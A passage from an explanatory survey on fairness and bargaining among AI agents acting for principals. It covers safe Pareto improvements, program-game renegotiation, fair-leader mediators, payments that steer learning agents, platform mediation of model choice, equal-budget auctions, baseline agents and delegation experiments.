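The experiments made agreement easier than it would often be in practice. The agents using welfare functions knew each other's rewards, and the flexible ones chose from a short list written by the researchers. In practice, principals with private payoffs could disguise a self-serving demand as a principle of fairness.

### Safe Pareto improvements

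Principals who cannot agree on a fair outcome may still be able to reduce the harm from their disagreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study principals who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each principal tells its representative to play as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint change to these instructions that never leaves any principal worse off than under the default, no matter how the representatives would have played.

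Suppose two companies send agents to settle who gets a licence. Each agent either demands the licence or yields. If both demand it, the companies go to court at great expense. If both companies gave up the right to sue, a clash would be much cheaper. But a company that did this alone would get −10 while the other got 8, so neither does it by default.

| Agents' choices | Payoffs if both companies can sue | Payoffs if neither can sue |
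|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −9, −9 | −1, −1 |
| Only the first demands | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Only the second demands | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

A safe improvement then works as follows:

1. The companies make a binding agreement that neither will sue.
2. Each tells its agent to choose as if a clash still cost 9.
3. The agents face the same numbers as before, so they make the same choices.
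4. The companies receive the real payoffs in the last column.

If both agents demand the licence, each company saves 8, and nothing changes in any other case. The companies don't have to predict what the agents will do or agree on who deserves the licence.

The second step, instructing the agents to act as if a clash cost 9, is essential. In the original game's equilibrium where both agents randomise, each demands the licence one time in six, and the companies' average payoff is 2.67. If the agents knew that a clash cost only 1, they would demand the licence half the time, and the average would fall to 2. With the instruction, it rises to 2.89.

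The method assumes that agents never choose an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the other side does, so they never unilaterally give up the right to sue. It also assumes that they play equivalent games in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this second assumption formally for games that have the same structure once such inferior actions are removed.

The second assumption may be false for current AI systems. In the naming game, language models preferred one letter to another even though the payoffs were identical, so renaming the actions could change how they play. In the licence example the agents see the same payoffs as before, but some versions of the method rescale payoffs. Rescaling can also change the outcome. Gradual learners in the two-contract game reached a different contract when one agent's payoffs were divided by 20.

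### Choosing among improvements

There may be several safe improvements, and the principals may disagree about which to adopt. In the licence example, the companies could agree that if both agents demand the licence, the first company gets it, with payoffs of (5, 1), or that the second company gets it, with payoffs of (1, 5). Both outcomes are far better than (−9, −9), but each company prefers a different one, and if they cannot agree, they end up in court. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem.

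*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for agents that are computer programs and can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants each choose one of three time slots for a meeting. If both choose slot 1, their principals get payoffs of 3 and 1. Slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get nothing.

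Agents that can read each other's code may still fail to agree. Suppose two principals prefer different slots for a meeting, and each expects the other's program to give way to one that accepts only a single slot. Both then submit programs that accept only their own principal's favourite slot, and no meeting is scheduled.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates.
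2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, it plays its part in that improvement.
4. Otherwise, it follows its default.

If both programs replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by adding some form of renegotiation, provided the principal is certain that the other program will not punish it for doing so.

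The programs still have to propose the same improvement. In a more elaborate version, each program instead lists every improvement it would accept, and a fixed rule picks an efficient one from those on both lists. The list can depend on the other program. If it couldn't, a principal who listed a modest outcome to reach agreement with stubborn partners might get that outcome even with a partner that would have accepted something better for the principal.

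DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, this guarantees each principal a minimum payoff, equal to the least it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. A principal risks nothing by accepting improvements that leave the other principal at or below the other's minimum, because the other then has no reason to withdraw a better offer. If both accept such improvements, neither ends up below its minimum.

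| Game | Payoffs if the agents fail to match | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Concerts | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Three contracts, with lotteries | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

These minimums are low. In the meeting game they add up to 2, while slots 1 and 2 are each worth 4 in total. For the concerts, (2, 1) is also the most that two agents following different equilibria could get under the limit found by Stastny and colleagues. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their method cannot always secure more, because each principal may still insist on its favourite outcome above the minimum.

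The result also depends on the idealised conditions that the programs can read each other exactly, know all the payoffs and commit at the same time. If one principal moved first, its willingness to renegotiate might reveal private information. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open both this case and which plausible beliefs would violate their assumptions.

### How often the method applies

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often safe improvements exist. They generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player. They compared Oesterheld and Conitzer's method with "token games", in which the players choose labels that have no meaning of their own. The players commit beforehand to what they will do after each combination of labels, so that choosing labels becomes a copy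 of the original game with better payoffs.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain, but they prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on one fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Change the representatives' instructions | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments between players | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

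Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method applied in about one game in sixteen, slightly fewer than the share where players could agree on one outcome better than any they might otherwise reach. One reason is that the method needs actions the players would never take by default, such as giving up the right to sue, and many random games have none. Allowing payments removes this requirement and makes improvements far more common. But in 71% of the games that payments make improvable, only one player can gain, so the other has no reason of its own to take part.

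Random games are also a poor guide to real negotiations, where payoffs follow patterns and people can create new options. A costly lawsuit or strike usually has a cheaper substitute, so the licence example is more typical of real disputes than of random games.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a method that requires an outside investor and works in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. In one of their examples, which has the same payoffs as the licence game with lawsuits, the players can earn at most 6 together but lose 18 if both make the aggressive choice. They commit to an outcome worth 6 in total whatever they choose, and sell the investor a contract that pays 24 if both choose aggressively. That payment would still leave them with −18, so their incentives stay the same. If each player chooses aggressively one time in six, the contract is worth 0.67 on average, and selling it at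 that price raises the players' average total from 5.33 to 6. Only the investor needs to estimate how the players will choose.

### Improvements on an unequal default

A safe improvement does not have to correct an unequal default. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory, but instead accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would. Suppose the territory is worth 100, war does 20 worth of damage to each side, and A would win 90% of the time. War gives A 70 and B −10 on average, while the lottery gives them 90 and 10. Each gains 20, an even split of the surplus, but A still gets 90% of the territory's value on average. An equal lottery would not be a safe improvement, because it would give A only 50, less than the 70 it expects from war.

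The condition that makes an improvement safe can also stop the weaker side from using it to bargain harder. Suppose B would have given up the territory to avoid war, leaving A with 100 and B with nothing. If B knew that refusing would lead to the lottery instead of war, it would refuse and get 10, and A would get 90 instead of 100. The improvement is safe for A only if B's agent decides as if refusing still meant war, in which case B gives up the territory as before.

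An improvement can even favour an advantage in the sense used from the start. In a symmetric game of chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse, a player gets 5 for daring while the other swerves, and token games with payments offer no improvement. If only the first player's prize rises from 5 to 6, an improvement becomes possible, but only the first player gains from it:

| Choices | Default payoffs | Payoffs after the improvement |
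|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only the first dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

The equal division when both swerve becomes unequal. The second player cannot gain, because the outcome (6, 1) already has the highest possible total, which fixes that player's payoff there at 1. The player's other payoffs lie on both sides of 1, so any rescaling that raised some of them would lower others. The better-placed party does not always benefit, since in other games a player can be the only one to gain because the outcome with the highest total is the worst one for that player.

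The argument for safe improvements is that they remove destructive conflict without first requiring agreement on fairness. If A and B would otherwise have fought, the lottery leaves B with 10 instead of −10, and insisting on an equal division first could lead them to fight anyway. The argument is strongest when the default is a destructive fight that neither side wants. It is weaker when one side would give in by default, because there is then no conflict to remove and a safe improvement may leave that side no better off.

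## Design choices that change who gains

Safe improvements leave an unequal default in place. Designers who want to change the default can alter who moves first, the payoffs for each outcome, which agents interact, or how much people let their agents decide. Whose consent is needed depends on the change.

| Design choice | What it changes | Who has to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-leader mediator | Who moves first | Every agent that could otherwise lead |
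| Payments | What each combination of actions is worth | Whoever funds them |
| Limits on deployed agents | Which agents meet | The principals, unless a platform controls access |
| Equal budgets | Buying power over shared resources | The owners of those resources |
| Baseline agents | The weakest agent anyone has to rely on | Whoever pays for them, and the sites they visit |
| Mode of delegation | How often the agent's proposals take effect | Each user |

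### Making fair conduct the way to lead

An agent that commits first can often claim most of the surplus, so changing who commits first can change the division. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) use a mediator, a program that picks one agent to lead at each stage of a game. The leader acts first, and the followers choose the responses that give them the highest reward at that stage.

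In their version of chicken, the leader's action settles both payoffs:

| Leader's action | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 7 | 2 |
| Swerve | 2 | 7 |
| Brake | 6 | 6 |

A selfish leader goes straight. Each game lasts four rounds, and the totals depend on who leads and how:

| Pattern of play | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent always leads and goes straight | 28 | 8 |
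| Agents take turns, and each leader goes straight | 18 | 18 |
| Every leader brakes | 24 | 24 |

Taking turns makes the agents equal, but both would do better if all leaders braked. The mediator's objective is therefore to make the smallest total as large as possible. It works as follows:

1. For each agent that could lead next, the mediator estimates what every agent would go on to earn.
2. It adds what each agent has earned so far.
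3. It picks the leader for which the smallest of these sums is largest.
4. After the last round, it can transfer rewards between agents if the final leader acted unfairly.

The second step gives leaders a reason to brake. An agent that goes straight moves ahead by 5, so the mediator passes the lead to the other agent. If that agent also goes straight, each has 9 after two rounds, compared with 12 if both had braked.

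In the last round, a leader has no future turn to lose. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi tested a simple mediator that used only past rewards, and the agent they tracked learned to brake in the first three rounds and go straight in the fourth. If the other agent also braked whenever it led, that pattern would give the final leader 25 and the other agent 20. With the threat of a transfer, the agent braked in all four rounds. Taking more than 1 from a final leader that goes straight makes braking the better choice, and if the leader brakes, nothing is taken.

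Dodwadmath and Maghsudi describe the mediator's control as minimal because the mediator only selects leaders. But the last step also requires the mediator to be able to take rewards away from agents.

The experiments compared the full method with a fixed leader, alternating leaders, leaders chosen by vote, and two simpler mediators, using five training runs for each. In the game of chicken, the full method reached the highest possible minimum payoff with both two and four agents. It also came close to the best result in a prisoner's dilemma where the leader gets 2 and its follower 1 even if the leader cooperates, so the mediator also has to rotate the lead. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader.

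In a third game, the leader chose which resource the agents would collect. Some resources paid 5 to the agent that preferred them and 1 to the other, while a shared resource paid 4 to each. When only one agent had a selfish option, a mediator could let the other agent lead, and the simpler mediators also succeeded. When both agents had selfish options, only the full method consistently led them to choose the shared resource.

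Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that the agents reach the fairest outcome if they and the mediator know how the game works, leading is always an advantage, and each agent has exactly one action in each situation that maximises its chance of leading again. Followers in the model also never hold out for better terms.

The mediator also needs accurate information about rewards. An agent that underreported its rewards would seem to be behind, so it would lead more often. The experiments avoid this problem because the mediator has access to the true rewards.

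In the three-contract game, a mediator can change less, because each leader would name its favourite contract and no single contract treats the agents equally. The mediator can help the worse-off agent most by letting the row agent lead about 61% of the time, which reproduces the egalitarian lottery described earlier.

### Steering learners with payments

A mediator can also promise payments for certain actions without changing the order of moves. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give the example of two parties who must choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. If both choose ordinary language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3, and these payoffs are reversed if both choose a structured format. If their choices differ, each loses 2.

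Suppose the mediator promises 8 to any party that chooses ordinary language while the other chooses the structured format, so that this party would get 6 instead of −2. Each party then does better with ordinary language whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. The same promise for the structured format would lead both to choose that format, again with no payment. Whoever designs the payments therefore decides which party gets 5.

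Learning agents make such a promise more expensive because they try other actions before they settle. Suppose two no-regret learners play the two-contract game. A mediator wants them to reach contract 1, which pays (12, 20), rather than contract 0, which pays (5, 60). It promises the row agent 10 and the column agent 65 for naming contract 1 while the other names contract 0. Each agent now earns at least 5 less by naming contract 0 than by naming contract 1.

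If each learner's total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 500, each has named contract 0 at most 100 times. The mediator pays only in rounds where exactly one agent names contract 0, so it pays at most 7,500 in total, or 0.75 a round. Many standard learners have regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For these learners, the limit on the total payment would be ten times as high after a million rounds, but the limit per round would fall to 0.075.

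Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues established the general result in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. No fixed total budget is enough to steer such learners however long they play, but a budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds can be enough, so the average payment per round can shrink to zero. In games with several moves, steering is harder if the mediator sees only the agents' moves and not their full strategies, and a fixed limit on the payment per round is then not always enough.

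Payments can also make collusion profitable. In the two-contract example, the principals could agree that the row agent will always name contract 0 and the column agent contract 1. The mediator would then owe the column agent 65 every round. If that agent's principal passed 20 to the other, they would have 45 and 20, more than the 20 and 12 they get from contract 1. The communication example avoids this problem because a deliberate mismatch would bring the parties a total of 4, compared with 8 from agreement.

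### Mediating the choice of agents

Each principal chooses a model, a prompt and tools before any agent acts. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should intervene at this stage, because the best choice for one principal depends on what the others deploy.

In their main example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each picks a strong or a cheap model, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool slightly increases the surplus and strengthens the second party's bargaining position, but it costs money. These are three of the possible outcomes:

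| Agents deployed | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first row is the only equilibrium, although both parties would be better off in the second. If a platform bans the tool, the parties move to the third row, which Madmon and Tennenholtz count as an improvement because the total is higher. But the first party gets 0.72 more and the second gets 0.05 less, so an equal division becomes unequal.

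Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from simulated bargaining between 13 language models. They took a principal's payoff to be the average its model got against the other side's model. In the only equilibrium without mediation, one side uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gets 0.047, while the other uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gets 0.026.

They tried two kinds of mediation:

- **A restricted catalogue.** Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, without Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the total payoff by 11%. If that one model stayed in the catalogue, a second equilibrium appeared in which both sides used it, and the total was lower than with no restriction.
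- **Recommendations with vouchers.** The platform draws a pair of models at random, recommends one to each side and pays vouchers if both follow the advice. This raised the total by 30%, or by about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

These figures are calculated from fixed averages for older models, and no principals chose agents in response to the rules. The improvements are in the total, which can rise while one side loses, as the tool example shows. A platform that sells the models in a restricted catalogue would have its own reasons for restricting it.

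A ban requires a platform that supplies the models or tools, while vouchers suit services that already charge for computing. Open-source systems often have no central authority to enforce either. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a dominant party may lose from mediation and suggest that designers could require that every party gain, or penalise large individual losses.

### Equal budgets for shared resources

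A designer can give agents' users equal means instead of steering the agents towards an outcome. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed as a model of fair distribution. Every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and priority slots for urgent tasks.

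Under Dworkin's envy test, the auction succeeds if no user ends up preferring another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. Users can still end up with different resources because their preferences differ. Tomašev and colleagues describe two assistants trying to book the same accommodation. One gives way in return for currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user.

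The auction gives users equal budgets but doesn't make their agents equally capable. Suppose two users want only priority slots, 30 slots are available, and each user has 100 units of currency. Each gets 15 slots. If one user's agent produces 2 units of value per slot and the other's produces 1, the users get 30 and 15 units of value. The auction still passes the envy test, because both users hold identical bundles.

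Equal budgets still help the user with the weaker agent. If the other user had twice as much currency as well as the better agent, the slots would divide 20 to 10 and the value 40 to 10, a ratio of four to one. With equal budgets, the ratio of value is two to one.

Tomašev and colleagues present equal budgets as a way to counteract unequal capability, but they accept that more capable agents may still bid more effectively and make better use of what they win. An unskilled bidder could overpay for its first few slots and leave its user with less than 15, and then the auction would fail the envy test too.

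The scheme has other weak points. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, have no influence on prices. A person who creates fake accounts can collect several budgets. With 25 accounts in a market with 99 other people, one user would hold about 20% of the currency. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Wealthy users could also undo the equal start if they could buy the virtual currency with ordinary money, so the designer would have to restrict exchange between the two.

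No experiment has tested the proposed auction. It would also require the owners of computing power and data to give the shared pool resources that they could otherwise sell to the highest bidder.

### Baseline agents and matched opponents

Another approach is to narrow the gap between the agents. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a minimum level of help from AI agents. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Either kind of agent could also have a legal duty to act only in its user's interest.

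How much a baseline agent helps depends on the task. An adequate agent may be enough for a citizen completing a benefits application, because the applicant isn't competing against another agent. In a negotiation, the outcome depends on both agents. Everyone in Project Deal had a competent agent, but those with the weaker model still got worse prices. A baseline agent can therefore protect people from serious mistakes without removing the advantage of a premium agent.

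Sharp and colleagues describe several ways such policies could fail. A government that backs a single provider could lock users in and reduce competition. Heavy obligations could lead developers to withdraw from small countries, which might leave people there without any agent. Capping the most powerful agents would narrow the gap but could also hold back innovation.

A platform could instead match agents of similar capability. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-5-mini got a larger share of the surplus against a copy of itself than against GPT-5.2. But weaker pairs created less surplus, so a larger share would not always mean a larger payoff.

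Matching agents by ability would be difficult to do well. Agents of similar general capability can have very different bargaining habits, as Liang and Xu found with flagship models from different developers. Principals would have an incentive to make their agents look weak to get easier opponents. Matching also reduces the number of possible partners, and the only seller of a particular item may have a much better agent than the buyer.

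Even without such measures, agents might reduce existing inequality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that they could give ordinary people the kinds of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge or compare the terms of many contracts. Agents could also help people with the same complaint find one another and act together.

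Sharp and colleagues make a similar argument about consumers, whose agents could compare prices and detect deceptive practices on a large scale. They add that further model improvements may make little difference to many tasks, so cheap agents could become good enough for most people. Some workplace studies also found that AI tools helped less experienced staff most, though Sharp and colleagues caution that this may not continue when agents carry out whole tasks on their own.

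The argument is strongest where people currently have no help. A company may already have lawyers and pricing specialists, so an agent helps it less than it helps a customer who would otherwise have paid the charge. The argument is weaker where companies can respond by deploying better agents.

Platforms can also block consumers' agents. Amazon, WhatsApp and other companies restrict automated access in their terms of service. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Under such a rule, a retailer could shut out agents that compare its prices with competitors' prices.

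*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes three principles in response. People entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, platforms and agents should be open about their policies and purposes, and platforms should restrict agents only as much as needed to prevent specific harms. A public agent would need similar access rights to be very useful in commerce.

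### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Giving someone a good agent has little effect if they do not follow its advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of using the same AI system with 243 people, who bargained in groups of three. Each person had chips of several colours and a private value for each colour. They took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Each game lasted nine turns.

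Each participant played three games, with a different kind of assistance available in each:

- An adviser suggested a move, which the person could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the person had proposed.
- A delegate moved on the person's behalf.

On each turn, participants decided whether to use the assistance. The system ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had outperformed people when it played the game alone.

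The adviser was the favourite of 44% of people and the delegate of 19%, but groups achieved significantly larger total gains only when delegates were available. The evidence for individual gains is weaker. The estimated benefit for people who delegated was about 1.5 times the benefit of having the option, and the researchers call these gains suggestive.

The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own in all three conditions, so proposal quality does not explain the difference. With an adviser or coach, people often changed or ignored the proposals and made the kinds of trade they would have made anyway.

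Delegates also raised the surplus of participants who were not using them by 21.6%. Both sides must agree to a trade, so an agent that finds better trades offers gains to others as well as to its user. In this game, the agents mostly increased total surplus instead of taking surplus from people without assistance.

This result does not show that delegation benefits the weaker side in general, because everyone in a group had access to the same kind of assistance and the same model. If one person had a better model, the difference in quality could matter more with delegates than with advisers, because neither person would be filtering the proposals. Testing this would require giving people in the same group different models and varying whether they have advisers or delegates.

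The main obstacle is getting users to accept the arrangement that works best. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting a delegate act by default and giving its user a short time to veto each move. That might make people more willing to delegate, but frequent vetoes would bring back the problem the researchers found with advisers.

### Releasing a model to change the rules

The design choices so far assume a fixed set of models, but a party that can release a new model may be able to influence a regulator's choice of rules. Eilam Shapira, Roi Reichart and Moshe Tennenholtz call one form of this the "poisoned apple" effect in a January 2026 paper of the same name. A party releases a model that nobody ends up using, and gains because the release changes the regulator's decision.

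Suppose, for example, that a regulator chooses between two sets of market rules and wants the worse-off party to get as much as possible. The table gives the payoffs of parties A and B after they choose the best models for themselves.

| Market rules | Before A releases a new model | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
| Second set | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |

Before the release, the regulator chooses the first set of rules, because the worse-off party gets 5 under it and 4 under the second. The new model would give A a large advantage under the first set but is no use under the second. After the release, the regulator therefore switches to the second set, where the worse-off party gets 4 instead of 2. Both parties keep their old models, but A's payoff has risen from 5 to 7 and B's has fallen from 5 to 4.

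The regulator is right to choose the second set, which is now the fairer of the two. A gains by making the first set worse for B, much as a party can gain under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule by adding an extreme option that nobody will select.

Shapira and colleagues studied how new models affect bargaining, trade between parties with different information, and persuasion. They found that adding models could greatly change both the equilibrium payoffs and the regulator's preferred rules. A regulator may therefore sometimes gain by releasing a model itself.

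They conclude that regulators need rules that adapt as models change. In the example, however, A exploits the regulator's willingness to adapt. If the regulator had committed to the first set, A would have had no reason to release the model for this purpose, but if A released it anyway, B would get only 2. Banning the new model under the first set would restore the payoffs of 5 each, but the regulator would have to control which models the parties use and distinguish a manipulative release from a useful one.

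### When a favoured party accepts an equalising rule

A party that does well under the current rules has a reason to refuse new ones. A party that gets 70% of the surplus gains from an equal split only if the total surplus grows by more than 40%. Some of the changes above can increase the total, as delegates did in the chip game, but an equalising rule may also reduce it.

Compensation can secure consent if the total payoff rises and the parties can pay one another. In the tool example, the second party loses 0.05 from the ban and the first party gains 0.72, so any payment between those amounts from the first to the second leaves both better off. In a move from contract 0 to the egalitarian lottery, however, the column agent would lose 36.1 and the row agent would gain only 18.9, which is too little for the row agent's principal to compensate the other in full.

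A party may also accept an equalising rule if it is unsure whether it would be favoured without one. In the chicken game with leaders, an agent gets 28 if it always leads, 8 if it always follows and 24 under a mediator that persuades every leader to brake. An agent that cares only about its average payoff would accept the mediator if it thought its chance of becoming the permanent leader was below 80%. Developers are therefore more likely to agree on such rules before they know whose agents will be strongest.

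A party that is uncertain of its role can still prefer an unequal contract. A principal that expects to be the row party and the column party equally often averages 32.5 under contract 0, which is unequal, and 23.9 under the egalitarian lottery. It would do better to accept contract 0 and rely on the roles to even out. A principal that is always the row party doesn't benefit from this averaging.

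If the weaker party can choose another partner, the favoured party may have to make concessions, but only enough to keep the other from leaving. If the row agent could get 6 elsewhere, a lottery with a 3.2% chance of contract 2 would match that and still leave the column agent with about 58. The column agent would need to offer an equal split only if the row agent's outside option were worth about 23.9.

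A regulator or platform with enough control can impose a rule without the favoured party's consent. That party can then try to influence the rule, release a new model or take its business elsewhere. Madmon and Tennenholtz's suggestion that every party should gain would reduce this resistance but also give the favoured party a veto. A mediator bound by that condition could divide new gains more equally, but could not reduce what the favoured party already gets.
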